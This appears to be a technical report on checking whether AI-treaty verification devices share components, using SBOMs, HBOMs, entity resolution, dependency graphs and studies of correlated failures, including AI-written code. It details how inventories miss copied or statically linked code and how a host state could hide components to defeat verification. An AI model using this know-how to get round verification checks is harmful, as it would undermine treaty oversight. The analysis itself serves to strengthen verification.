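To generate a software bill of materials (SBOM), a developer adds an option to the normal build command. The package manager then reads its list of resolved packages, including those that other packages depend on, and can compare it with the build system's record of what it used. This comparison helps exclude libraries that a program needs only on other operating systems. If the tap's software runs on Linux, for example, the SBOM can leave out a library that only the Windows version needs.

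If SBOM generation fails, the build reports an error, which avoids the silent failures that Prado and colleagues found. Developers can also generate an SBOM separately after the build, but that command always prints a warning that the list may be inaccurate, because the project's dependencies could have changed since the build.

The pitch leaves hashes, signatures and licence detection for later, and its sample records do not name a supplier. It also leaves open how to handle prebuilt binaries. A participant in the discussion asked whether the analysis would stop at such a binary, and whether it would cover libraries that development kits link into the finished program. The sensor vendor would face the same question about its communications module. wolfBoot's SBOM tool has a similar limit with chip vendors' development kits.

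None of the researchers above measured the accuracy of build-time SBOMs. The argument for them is based on how they work, and it is strong for statically linked code. But usually only the vendor can produce a build-time SBOM, so the inspecting party would have to trust the vendor unless it could watch or repeat the build.

A build-time list also can't include files that someone adds later. Reddypalle and colleagues recommend tying the SBOM to the build and searching the finished software for unexplained files before publishing it. Verification devices need both steps, because the build record can show a merged library and the search can find a program that an engineer installed by hand.

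### The missing suppliers

An inspecting party that wants to know whether two devices depend on the same company needs the supplier's name for each component. This is one of the worst-filled fields in every test that covered it. Prado and colleagues found that Syft, Trivy and cdxgen never filled it in, for either JavaScript or Rust. Wang and colleagues found more variation:

| Tool | Supplier filled in, C and C++ | Supplier filled in, Python | Supplier correct, Python |
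|---|---|---|---|
| sbom-tool | 82% | 62% | 10% |
| ScanCode | 10% | 39% | No packages matched |
| cdxgen | 1% | 23% | 18% |
| Syft | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| gh-sbom | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ORT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The "filled in" figures cover all the projects in each language, while the "correct" figures cover only the 100 that the researchers checked by hand, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, sbom-tool filled in the supplier field far more often than it filled it in correctly. A wrong supplier could do more harm than a blank, because it might hide a real overlap or suggest a false one, and nobody would know to check it.

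The supplier field is hard to fill because a project's own files seldom list each library's supplier. Tools have to look the name up online, and many don't. Even people can't always find it. The researchers could verify a supplier for only 513 of the 660 Python packages.

The package URL can sometimes identify a package's producer when the inventory doesn't name one. For C and C++, gh-sbom and sbom-tool provided a package URL for nearly every package, cdxgen for 66% and Syft for 48%. A GitHub package URL includes the code's owner, who is often the producer, but a Linux distribution's package URL does not.

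The vendor of a verification device could research the names and enter them by hand. That would be manageable for a short list like 3mdeb's inventory of server firmware, where nearly every entry comes from AMD. It would be much harder for the JavaScript project in the lockfile test, which has more than 7,000 dependencies.

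## Matching the inventories and finding what the layers share

Even when vendors look up every supplier by hand, two of them may write the same supplier's name differently, and component names vary just as much. The inspecting party therefore has to work out which entries refer to the same thing before it can tell what two devices share. It could do this in six steps:

1. Normalise the names, so that differences in spelling and layout disappear.
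2. Resolve companies and part numbers, so that each real company or part has a single entry.
3. Join the inventories into one directed graph, with arrows from each layer to its devices and from each component to whatever it depends on.
4. For each layer, collect everything the arrows lead to.
5. Intersect the collections to find what appears in more than one.
6. Rank the shared components by how many layers reach them.

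The individual steps come from commercial and academic work on bills of materials. Nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on verification devices.

### Three invented inventories

The devices, companies and parts below are all invented. Indentation shows what depends on what, and each entry appears as its vendor wrote it.

```
Network tap
    logging program
        messaging package
            SealLib 4.2
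        LogPack 2.1
    bootloader
    network processor NP-40       made by Westfab, Plant 1

Power-sensor logger
    measuring program
        LogPack 2.1
    current-sensing chip CS-3     made by Eastmoor Devices
    communications module CM-7
        module firmware
            Vellum CryptoKit 5.0
        microcontroller VX-200    made by Harbour Semi, Fab 2

On-chip attestation system
    attestation firmware
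        ostra:seallib-4.1
        report formatter
    boot code
    random-number generator
    security processor SP-9       made by Harbour Semiconductor Ltd, Fab 2
```

The attestation system is the AI chip feature that signs reports of what the chip ran. LogPack compresses data. SealLib is a cryptographic library from the company Ostra. Vellum later bought Ostra and renamed the library CryptoKit.

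A program that compares the component names as written finds one overlap: LogPack, in the tap and the logger. There are really three.

### Normalising the names

Many mismatches come from the tools that write the inventories. Wang and colleagues found that gh-sbom puts the package manager's name before the package's name, so a Python package's name might start with "pip:". Prado and colleagues counted 305 cases in which Syft put a folder name before the package's name. For one JavaScript package, the three tools they tested each gave a different version: cdxgen gave the identifier of a code snapshot, Syft a download address, and Trivy the ordinary version number, 0.1.3.

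The inspecting party can remove most of these differences with simple rules. It should put names in lower case, strip prefixes and folder names, merge duplicate entries, and move the version into a separate field. It should also keep the original record next to the cleaned one, so both sides can check how a match was made. In the example, "SealLib 4.2" and "ostra:seallib-4.1" both become "seallib", which reveals a second overlap, between the tap and the attestation system.

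Separating out the version matters because package URLs usually contain it. In *Comparing Bills of Materials*, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared SBOMs for two releases of ThingsBoard, a platform for managing networked devices. The releases had 201 component names in common but only 12 package URLs. About a quarter of the components had no package URL at all.

A matching rule can also be too strict about versions. Wang and colleagues score each pair of entries from 0 to 3, with up to one point each for the name, the version and the package URL. Two entries match only if their names are identical and their total is at least 2. The two real wolfSSL records described earlier, AMD's for version 5.7.2 and Mind's for version 5.9.1, have no package URLs. They get 1 point for the name and about 0.86 for the version, a total of about 1.86, so a program using this rule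 would treat them as different packages.

That rule suits its original purpose of comparing several tools' results for the same project, where the versions should agree. But an inspecting party wants to know whether two devices contain the same library in any version, so it should accept a match on the name alone and compare versions afterwards. For C and C++ projects, the measured agreement between ORT and Microsoft's sbom-tool fell from 76% when a matching name was enough to 3% when the threshold rose to 1.5, mainly because ORT seldom provides a package URL.

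Some entries aren't components. Reichmann and colleagues found that Trivy lists lockfiles, such as Rust's `Cargo.lock`, as applications. Two unrelated devices with Rust software could appear to share a component called "Cargo.lock", so the inspecting party should delete such entries. Four of the five tools in the same test listed Rust itself as a component. The researchers count this as an error, but the entry is useful to an inspecting party that wants build tools on the list.

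### Resolving companies and part numbers

Connecting SealLib to Vellum CryptoKit takes entity resolution, which means deciding whether two different names or part numbers refer to the same component or company. Cleaning up the spelling won't connect them. CISA leaves guidance on entity resolution to future work, but its HBOM framework gives real examples of the difficulty, along with one fictional part number. The last column of the table is an inference.

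| Difficulty | CISA's example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Several forms of one company name | Intel, Intel Corp, Intel Corporation | Removing endings such as "Corp" |
| Abbreviation | ASE, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering | A list of known names |
| Punctuation | RTZ-1234-LPIGE4453, RTZ1234LPIGE4453 (fictional) | Removing hyphens |
| Sales name and part number | Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888, SM8350 | The maker's product documents |
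| Takeover | Cerent 87-21-00002, Cisco 800-06742-01 | A record of old and new part numbers |
| One name for many parts | Samsung DDR4 64GB memory, with 21 part numbers | The full part number |
| Brand name | PowerTrunk, a brand of Hytera | Records of who owns what |

Simple text rules solve only the Intel and punctuation cases. "Snapdragon 888" and "SM8350" share almost no characters, so a program needs a table that lists them as the same chip. The Cisco part got a new number after Cisco bought Cerent. Devices built before and after such a takeover could contain the same part under two numbers, and CISA warns that inventory systems may not link the numbers.

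Existing company registers will help only partly. CISA names three that buyers use to identify suppliers (DUNS, SAM and CAGE), but notes that they are incomplete, especially for small or foreign component makers. In a treaty between rival states, many makers will be foreign to at least one side. The treaty could instead require each vendor to list every name and part number a component has had, and the company that owns its maker. The parties could collect these in a joint table, with the evidence for each entry.

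Names can also be too general. *Comparing Bills of Materials* gives the example of the AD7579, a converter chip. The AD7579JN is the same chip with a particular package and temperature range. If one inventory gives the short name and another the long one, the devices share a circuit design but perhaps not the exact part. The graph could have an entry for the chip family, with the specific part numbers under it. A search for design flaws would use the family, and a search for a sabotaged batch would use the part number and date code.

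When the inspecting party is unsure whether two entries refer to the same part, it is safer to keep the match, mark it as possible, and check it by hand. Someone will probably notice a false match when they look into the overlap, but if the party mistakes one part for two, it misses a real overlap and nobody has a reason to look.

In the example, the table of names would show that CryptoKit and SealLib are the same library, so all three devices contain it. It would also show that Harbour Semi and Harbour Semiconductor Ltd are the same company.

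### Using structure to reduce the number of near matches

Checking doubtful matches by hand is practical only if there aren't too many of them. *Comparing Bills of Materials* describes three ways to compare two inventories:

- A list comparison counts every entry, so it shows that one board has four of a certain chip and another has five.
- A set comparison ignores quantities and shows only which names appear in both.
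- A graph comparison also takes into account where each component sits and what it connects to.

A set comparison is usually enough to find shared components, because one copy of a faulty library does as much harm as four. A graph comparison is more useful for sorting near matches.

*Visualizing Comparisons of Bills of Materials* (Jones and Tate, 2023) describes a program that turns each bill of materials into a graph, with components as nodes and relationships as the lines between them. The program starts at a component known to be in both graphs and follows each chain of connections to its end before trying the next. At each step it looks for a component in the other graph with the same neighbours and the same name or hash, and merges the two. In a second pass over the remaining components, it draws a line between any two with similar names and the same neighbours to suggest a match, but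 does not merge them.

The laboratory's researchers tested the method on software and hardware:

| | Two releases of ThingsBoard | Two units of one hardware product |
|---|---|---|
| Components listed | 230 and 234 | 156 and 169 |
| Near matches from names alone | 887 | 743 |
| Near matches in the same position | 7 | 21 |

They used Jaro-Winkler, a common measure of similarity between words, with a cut-off of 0.85 that they describe as arbitrary. The seven software matches were mostly libraries whose names had changed slightly between releases, such as "commons-collections" and "commons-collections4". At least one match wrongly paired two different libraries, "springfox-boot-starter" and "spring-boot-starter-webflux".

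The hardware comparison found typing errors, such as a 5 in place of an S, and parts that the manufacturer had replaced with equivalents. One unit also contained a circuit board that the other lacked, which surprised the researchers. Although the units were the same product, one had parts from 17 vendors and the other from 14, with 13 vendors in common.

These results don't carry over directly to a comparison between a tap and a sensor. Two units of one product have nearly the same structure, so a component should be in the same place in both. In the example, SealLib is under a messaging package in the tap and under a module's firmware in the logger. A rule that requires the same neighbours would discard this match, the most important one. The researchers also don't say how many true matches their rule discarded.

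The inspecting party could use the method unchanged to compare two units of the same device, or a device before and after an update. To compare different devices, it could match components by what they contain and ignore what they are part of. For example, two communications modules with different brand names but nearly identical parts lists are probably the same module.

### Joining the inventories into one graph

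Once the names match, the inspecting party can merge the inventories into one graph. Each layer points to its devices, each device to its components, and each component to whatever it depends on. Each chip also points to the factory that made it. SealLib has a single node, with versions 4.1, 4.2 and 5.0 recorded on it, and three chains of arrows lead to it.

For uncertain matches, the inspecting party could adopt Jones and Tate's suggested links and run the search both with and without them. A person needs to check any overlap that appears only with the links.

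To collect everything a layer depends on, a program starts at the layer's node, follows every arrow, and marks each node it reaches. SBOMs often contain loops, and the marks stop the program from following them forever.

Some inventories list a component but omit the link that leads to it. In one project tested by Prado and colleagues, Trivy left out a development package but kept a library that only this package needed, and attached the library directly to the project. Trivy should have left out both. But when the program builds a dependency map, it should also attach unlinked components directly, by adding an arrow from the device to every component that has none leading to it. If a device's SBOM lists a library, the device contains that library, even if the SBOM doesn't show which component needs it.

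Comparing the three collections at each stage gives these overlaps:

| Stage | Shared by two layers | Shared by all three | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names as written | LogPack (tap, logger) | None | 1 |
| Names normalised | LogPack (tap, logger); SealLib (tap, attestation) | None | 2 |
| Companies and parts resolved | LogPack (tap, logger) | SealLib | 2 |
| Factories added | LogPack (tap, logger); Harbour Fab 2 (logger, attestation) | SealLib | 3 |

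A full graph would also include the companies that write software. The example leaves them out because adding Vellum would only repeat the overlap in SealLib.

Ranked by the number of layers that share them, SealLib comes first, and LogPack and Harbour's factory tie for second. The ranking should count layers, not devices, because two taps that share a library belong to the same layer and would be expected to fail together anyway. Determining whether a flaw in a component could defeat a layer takes a separate analysis.

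The lists for real devices will be much longer. If a tap and an analysis computer run the same version of Linux, they may share hundreds of its packages. The program can put these under a single heading, "Linux", as long as the same layers use all of them. A package that a third layer also uses should keep its own entry, or the heading would hide that layer's use of it.

### A real comparison of two "independent" systems

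*The Multibillion Dollar Software Supply Chain of Ethereum* (Soto-Valero, Monperrus and Baudry, 2022) compares the dependencies of Besu and Teku, the two main versions of Ethereum's software written in Java, to find those they share. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. Its community encourages different teams to write their own versions of the software so that the network doesn't depend on any one version.

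| | Besu | Teku | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside libraries | 355 | 293 | 190 |
| Suppliers of those libraries | 165 | 146 | 92 |

More than half of Besu's libraries were also in Teku, and nearly two thirds of Teku's were in Besu. One of the shared libraries was log4j, which contained the Log4Shell vulnerability. One flaw could therefore have affected both programs, even though they had different developers and plans.

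Once found, such an overlap can also be easy to remove. Soto-Valero and colleagues estimate that moving Besu to another logging library would require changing fewer than ten files.

A tap and a power sensor may well have less in common than Besu and Teku, because they do different jobs and their developers may use different programming languages. Matching their components would also be harder, because Java libraries have standard names in public registries, while a sensor's firmware may contain C code with no registry name.

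The overlap can also change quickly. Over the year before the comparison, Besu gained 127 libraries and 49 new suppliers, and Teku gained 79 libraries and 22 new suppliers. The inspecting party would have to rebuild its dependency map whenever a device's software changed.

### How missing entries compound

The six steps can find an overlap only if the component appears in the inventory of each layer that contains it. Suppose an inventory lists any given component with probability 0.8, and that a miss in one inventory makes a miss in another no more likely. A component that two layers share then appears in both inventories with probability

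0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64,

and a component that three layers share appears in all three with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

Inventories that are each 80% complete would reveal only about half of the components shared by all three layers. Even 80% may be optimistic, since the best tool in the Python test by Wang and colleagues found 58.5% of packages. At that rate, the inventories would reveal about 34% of the components shared by two layers and 20% of those shared by all three.

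Depth makes this worse. If each supplier relies on the next one for information, a component deep inside the device appears only if every link above it is on record. With a probability of 0.9 for each link, a component five links down appears in one inventory with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

and in two inventories with probability 0.59² ≈ 0.35.

| Probability that the component appears in | One inventory | Both of two | All three |
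|---|---|---|---|
| Each component listed with probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Five links down, each recorded with probability 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Mistakes in matching lower these numbers further. If the inspecting party recognises that two names refer to the same component nine times out of ten, the 0.64 falls to 0.58.

Partial matches will also be common. If each inventory is 80% complete, a component in all three layers has a 38% chance of appearing in exactly two inventories, and it would then be ranked too low, as if only two layers shared it. When a component appears in two inventories, the inspecting party should therefore search for it directly in the third layer.

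### Why one tool for every layer can hide the same component

The calculations above assume that misses are independent. Misses probably won't be independent if every vendor uses the same SBOM tool, because the tool will miss the same kinds of components each time. For example, a tool that can't detect copied source code will miss a copied library in the tap, the logger and the attestation system.

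Take the extreme case, in which the tool lists 80% of components and misses the same 20% everywhere. For a component that two layers share, the outcomes are:

| | Independent misses | Same misses in both |
|---|---|---|
| In both inventories | 64% | 80% |
| In only one | 32% | 0% |
| In neither | 4% | 20% |

Using one tool reveals 80% of the overlaps straight away instead of 64%, but the other 20% appear in neither inventory. When the misses are independent, another 32% of the shared components appear in only one of the two inventories, and the inspecting party can look for each of those in the other device. If it found them all, it would know about 96% of the overlaps.

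Using a different tool for each layer doesn't guarantee independent misses, because different tools can miss the same components. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that when Trivy and Syft read a common type of Python dependency list, both leave out the packages that the listed ones depend on. Suppose the analysis software in two layers depends on the same library through different packages. The library would be missing from both SBOMs even if one vendor used Trivy and the other used Syft.

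Reichmann and colleagues found that all five tools they tested missed some of the same components. They wrote small test programs in six languages, with known components, and ran every tool on each program. No tool found a library whose source file they had copied into the project, or one they had statically linked into a C or Rust program. No tool noticed when a program in another language called the standard C library, libc. A scan of a complete operating system might have listed libc from the package records, but a small device may not have such records.

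The best compromise is probably to run the same two or three tools on every device and combine their results. The inventories would then use consistent names, and each tool could fill some of the others' gaps. To find copied or statically linked code, the inspecting party would need to check build records or examine the finished firmware.

### What a result is worth as evidence

An overlap between the inventories is useful because both sides can check it. The inspecting party can name the component, ask both vendors about it and look for it in both devices. These checks should reveal a false match.

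An empty result gives the inspecting party nothing to check, and it could mean either that the devices share nothing important or that an inventory is incomplete. Suppose the inspecting party starts with a 50% estimate that two layers share a critical component, and the search reports an overlap 5% of the time when there is none. If the inventories are 80% complete and their omissions are independent, finding an overlap raises the estimate to about 93%. Finding nothing lowers it to about 27%, or only to about 41% if the component would be five links down.

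These inputs are made up, but the last case doesn't depend on them much. If the shared component is a cryptographic library that both vendors copied into their source code, and none of their tools can detect copied code, an empty result leaves the estimate at about 50%, where it started.

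## Deciding which shared components matter, and what no inventory shows

A search of real devices may return hundreds of overlaps, and most will probably be harmless. Before asking anyone to redesign a device, the inspecting party needs to work out how much damage each shared component could do.

### The cost of one shared component

The earlier calculation for a shared library can also show which improvements reduce the joint risk most. With new illustrative inputs, suppose three layers each fail from their own causes with probability 0.05, and a shared component fails with probability 0.01 and takes all of them down. All three fail together with probability

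0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1.0% of the time. Three independent layers with the same individual failure rate (0.0595) would do so about 0.02% of the time, roughly 48 times less often.

Almost all of the 1.0% joint risk comes from the shared component, so improving the rest of each device hardly helps. Halving every layer's own failure rate lowers the joint risk from 1.012% to 1.002%, while halving the shared component's failure rate lowers it to 0.51%.

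If only two of the three layers contain the component, all three fail together with probability 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.0006. This is about one-sixteenth of the probability when all three contain it, which supports ranking overlaps by the number of layers they reach. The exception is a component found in every layer serving a particular subgoal, which is as dangerous as one found in all three layers.

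### Overlaps that do little harm

The 0.01 in this calculation is the chance of a fault that defeats every layer containing the component. For many overlaps the real chance is much lower, because a device can contain faulty code without ever running it. In the invented example, suppose the tap uses the SealLib library to sign logs and the logger's module uses it only to encrypt a network connection. A flaw in the encryption code would then leave the tap's signatures intact.

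Two devices may also contain different versions of a component, only one of which has the flaw. A difference in version is weak reassurance on its own, because versions can share many flaws. *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2019) counted 165 published vulnerabilities in Windows Server 2016 by the end of 2017, of which 114 also affected Windows Server 2008.

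A loud failure does less harm than a silent one. If LogPack, the compression library in the tap and the logger, crashes, the logs stop arriving and inspectors notice. If SealLib produces signatures that an attacker can forge, the logs keep arriving and look normal. The same component can fail in both ways. LogPack would fail silently if a flaw let specially prepared data take control of the device. Even a loud failure is dangerous if repairs take weeks, because the host party could use the outage to break the rules.

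### What a VEX statement can settle

Vendors can use a standard document called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) to report whether a known vulnerability affects their product. For example, a vendor might explain that its device contains a flawed library but never runs the flawed code. According to CISA, such advisories narrow down the software at risk and save effort when "a trusted source" finds that a potential risk is not an actual one. CISA leaves detailed guidance on combining them with SBOMs to future work.

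VEX documents are of limited use for sorting overlaps because they cover only known vulnerabilities. A vendor cannot use one to rule out undiscovered flaws, including any that a host party planted. A host government could also press the vendor to make a false statement, as it could with an SBOM. A true statement can become false after a firmware update or a change in settings.

VEX statements would be more useful after researchers announce a flaw in a shared library. The inspecting party could ask the vendors of all the affected devices for statements by the same deadline. It could then test any claim that the faulty code never runs, starting with cases where two vendors disagree about the same version.

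### Causes with no shared entry

Two devices can also fail together when their inventories have nothing in common. The examples and checks below are inferences about verification devices.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both the tap and the logger | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both vendors correctly follow a treaty rule for signing logs, but the rule has a loophole | Separate reviews of the specification |
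| Compiler or build service | It inserts the same malicious code into both programs | Build records; a second build with another compiler |
| Signing key | Anyone who steals the key can install altered firmware on both | A list of the public keys each device accepts |
| Standard algorithm | A mathematical break lets an attacker forge both sets of logs | A cryptographic bill of materials |
| Copied code under another name | Both contain the same flaw | Comparison of the source code or firmware |

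The entries proposed earlier for build tools, signing keys and algorithms would cover some of these causes. A shared build service is easy to overlook. Two vendors might use different compilers but run them on the same company's computers, where an intruder could alter both products.

Decades ago, Joseph and Avizienis proposed using several independently written compilers to detect and counter a malicious one, according to *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013).

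Adding fields to a bill of materials won't reveal a shared mistake in the vendors' thinking. The best evidence on such mistakes comes from experiments in which people wrote the same program separately.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of that assumption.

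Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

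Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the programs had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

For a treaty, it matters more how often all the programs in a group fail together, because a violator has to get past every layer. The published counts imply that an average group of three programs all failed together on about one input in a million. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about one input in six billion. Redundancy still helped a great deal, since the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But assuming independence would have meant underestimating the joint risk by a factor of about 7,000.

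SBOMs would have shown almost no shared components, because the two universities used different compilers and the only code the researchers gave every student was a small function for comparing numbers. The shared faults came from mistakes in mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

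Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, possibly because ordinary testing removes one-off mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, testing each verification device more thoroughly might not make the layers much more independent.

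### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students rejected the experiment. They called the programming process "casual" and said the acceptance tests were too few and the problem too small. They expected a more rigorous method to remove most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed from six programs before acceptance.

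Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for such failures. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities that had reached the same conclusion as theirs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports that experiment. Knight co-wrote it, as did John Kelly, one of the critics.

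Knight and Leveson made the stronger case about independence. Neither side had a controlled comparison, so it remained unclear whether a stricter development process would reduce shared failures. Some critics overstated Knight and Leveson's conclusion. They found that the independence assumption failed for one application and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

A tap and a power logger do different jobs, so their developers will mostly work from different specifications and may make fewer of the same mistakes. The result probably applies best to functions that a treaty would specify once for every layer, such as signing logs or setting clocks.

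Testing can't show that failures are independent if the parties want extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

### When AI writes both programs

Many vendors now use AI to write code, so two devices may contain mistakes from the same model. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems, in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

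Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error: they calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs often failed together even when they were written in different languages. In 81 of the 146 such pairs of faulty programs that the study compared, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

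*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%, so mixing models helps but does not make failures independent. None of the 17 fields in the 2026 minimum elements records which model wrote a component. Treaty parties could ask vendors for this information, at least for code that signs or checks evidence.

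### What operating systems share

Operating systems provide evidence from finished products. Garcia and colleagues examined 2,270 vulnerabilities published between 1994 and 2011 and counted how many affected more than one of 11 systems. The amount of overlap depended heavily on whether the systems had a common ancestor:

| Pair of systems | Vulnerabilities in each | In both |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 and 560 | 265 |
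| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (both BSD) | 153 and 279 | 57 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 |

The researchers also looked at servers that had no extra applications and that an attacker could reach only over a network. Just seven vulnerabilities affected four or more systems in this setup. Three of these, including the only one that affected six systems, were in the code for TCP, a standard protocol for sending data over networks. These three could make a system unavailable but did not expose or alter its data. An inspecting party would probably notice if an attack using one of them took a network tap offline.

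These figures may understate the overlap between Linux systems. Gorbenko and colleagues point out that the vulnerability database lists the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as a separate product, so Garcia and colleagues may have missed flaws in it. In their own study of six systems from 2012 to 2017, Gorbenko and colleagues found 85 vulnerabilities common to the Linux systems from Ubuntu, Red Hat and Novell, 59 of them in the kernel. Windows shared no vulnerabilities with the other five.

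An inspecting party could make the same mistake if one SBOM lists "Ubuntu" and another lists "Red Hat", but neither lists the kernel. Buying from two vendors would then seem to give more protection than it does. Both studies also count only published vulnerabilities, so two systems with none in common may still share one that nobody has found.

Diversity can also make it easier to steal data. Gorbenko and colleagues modelled a service that runs on all three Linux systems at once. An attacker could shut it down only by using a flaw common to all three, and there were just 24 such remotely exploitable flaws. But an attacker could steal data by breaking into any one system, and 577 flaws allowed that, compared with 99 for the safest system on its own. Host parties worry about leaks from verification devices, so they may object to diversity that the inspecting party wants.

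### The Infineon chips

In 2017, researchers announced that a software library inside chips made by Infineon generated weak cryptographic keys. Anyone with a device's public key could feasibly calculate its secret private key. The flaw affected chips made as early as 2012, according to *Public disclosure* by CRoCS, the university research group that helped find it. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu were among the vendors that issued updates or guidance.

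The flaw was in Infineon's RSA library, version 1.02.013 according to the security company Rapid7. An HBOM that named the chip would have given its manufacturer and part number but would not have revealed the library. An SBOM from the device's vendor could also have missed the library, as it could miss other code built into a chip.

The HBOMs could still have helped. If two devices contained different Infineon chips, a search by manufacturer would have matched them, and the inspecting party could have asked Infineon what software the chips shared. A list of that software would have shown the overlap but not the flaw. The security company Qualys reports that affected devices were certified under two security standards, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria.

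Once researchers knew about the flaw, checking the keys would have worked better than searching inventories. CRoCS published tools that test whether a key is vulnerable. An inspecting party could run them on the public keys from every device and find the affected devices, even if no inventory mentioned the library.

### Replace, diversify, monitor or accept

The following rule is an inference from this evidence, and nobody appears to have tested it on verification devices. The inspecting party would ask four questions about each overlap, in this order:

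1. Could one fault in the component defeat two or more layers? If not, accept the overlap and record why, so that someone can check again after an update.
2. Does the component have a known flaw that an attacker could use against these devices, or could the host party secretly alter it? If so, replace it in every device.
3. Would inspectors notice a failure immediately and be able to repair it quickly? If so, monitor it.
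4. Would the failure be silent? If so, diversify by using a component with a different origin in at least one layer. If there is no sound alternative, monitor the component's output and stop treating the layers as independent.

The table applies the rule to the three overlaps in the earlier example and adds two invented ones.

| Shared component | Likely effect of a fault | Decision |
|---|---|---|
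| SealLib, in all three devices | An attacker forges records from every technical layer | Diversify first |
| Harbour's factory, used for the logger and the attestation system | Altered chips silently leak keys, but the tap still works | Diversify in the next production batch and examine sample chips until then |
| LogPack, in the tap and the logger | Logs stop arriving | Monitor, and isolate it from the signing keys |
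| Firmware signing key held by a company in the host state | The host party secretly installs altered firmware on two devices | Replace |
| Library for a status screen with no access to logs or keys | The screen goes blank | Accept |

Comparing outputs can reveal some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and set the signals to red if their outputs differed. Two verification devices could check each other's records in a similar way, but this would miss an error that both made.

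Less reliable replacements can still reduce the risk that all three layers fail together. In the opening calculation, suppose three different components replace the shared one, and each fails with probability 0.05, five times as often as the original. If they fail independently, all three layers fail together about 0.09% of the time instead of 1.0%. The experiments suggest that the real benefit would be smaller, and each layer would also fail more often on its own.

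Whether to share a component or use different versions of it also depends on what the component does. Diversity helps if the component produces evidence of violations, because an attacker has to defeat every version. If it protects the host party's secrets, one well-audited component may be safer, because an attacker facing several versions has to defeat only the weakest. An operating-system kernel often does both jobs, so the two parties could have good reasons to disagree about whether to share it.

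## Checking a declared inventory against the device

The rule for replacing, diversifying, monitoring or accepting a component works only if the inventories are accurate. Commercial SBOM practice assumes an honest author, so most work on SBOM quality deals with accidental tool errors. Under a treaty, a host party might gain by omitting an entry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect attempts to defeat verification to come from well-resourced states.

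The inspecting party therefore has to compare each inventory with the device. Software and chip security teams already have methods for this, but nobody appears to have tried them on AI treaty verification devices.

### What a signature proves

Under the 2026 minimum elements, the SBOM author should sign the file. Like AMD's signature on its chip records, this signature shows who signed the list and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the list is accurate. The sensor vendor could sign an SBOM that leaves out the cryptographic library, and the signature would still be valid.

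Signatures are still worth requiring because they establish who is responsible for the declaration. If inspectors later find an unlisted library, they can show what the vendor declared, and the vendor can't easily claim that someone else edited the file. If a consultant wrote the SBOM, the signature identifies the consultant rather than the company that made the software.

CISA excludes checks of accuracy, coverage and completeness from the scope of the minimum elements. It suggests using open-source repositories and binary analysis tools to find unlisted components, but gives no procedure or pass mark. A treaty annex would have to supply the procedure.

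### Rebuilding the software from source

A build is reproducible if anyone who has the same source code, tools and instructions can produce an identical file, down to the last bit. For the network tap, the check would go like this:

1. The vendor hands over the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and other build tools, and the build settings.
2. The inspecting party builds the firmware on its own isolated computer.
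3. It computes the hash of the result and compares it with the hash of the vendor's release.
4. It generates an SBOM during its own build and compares that with the vendor's SBOM.

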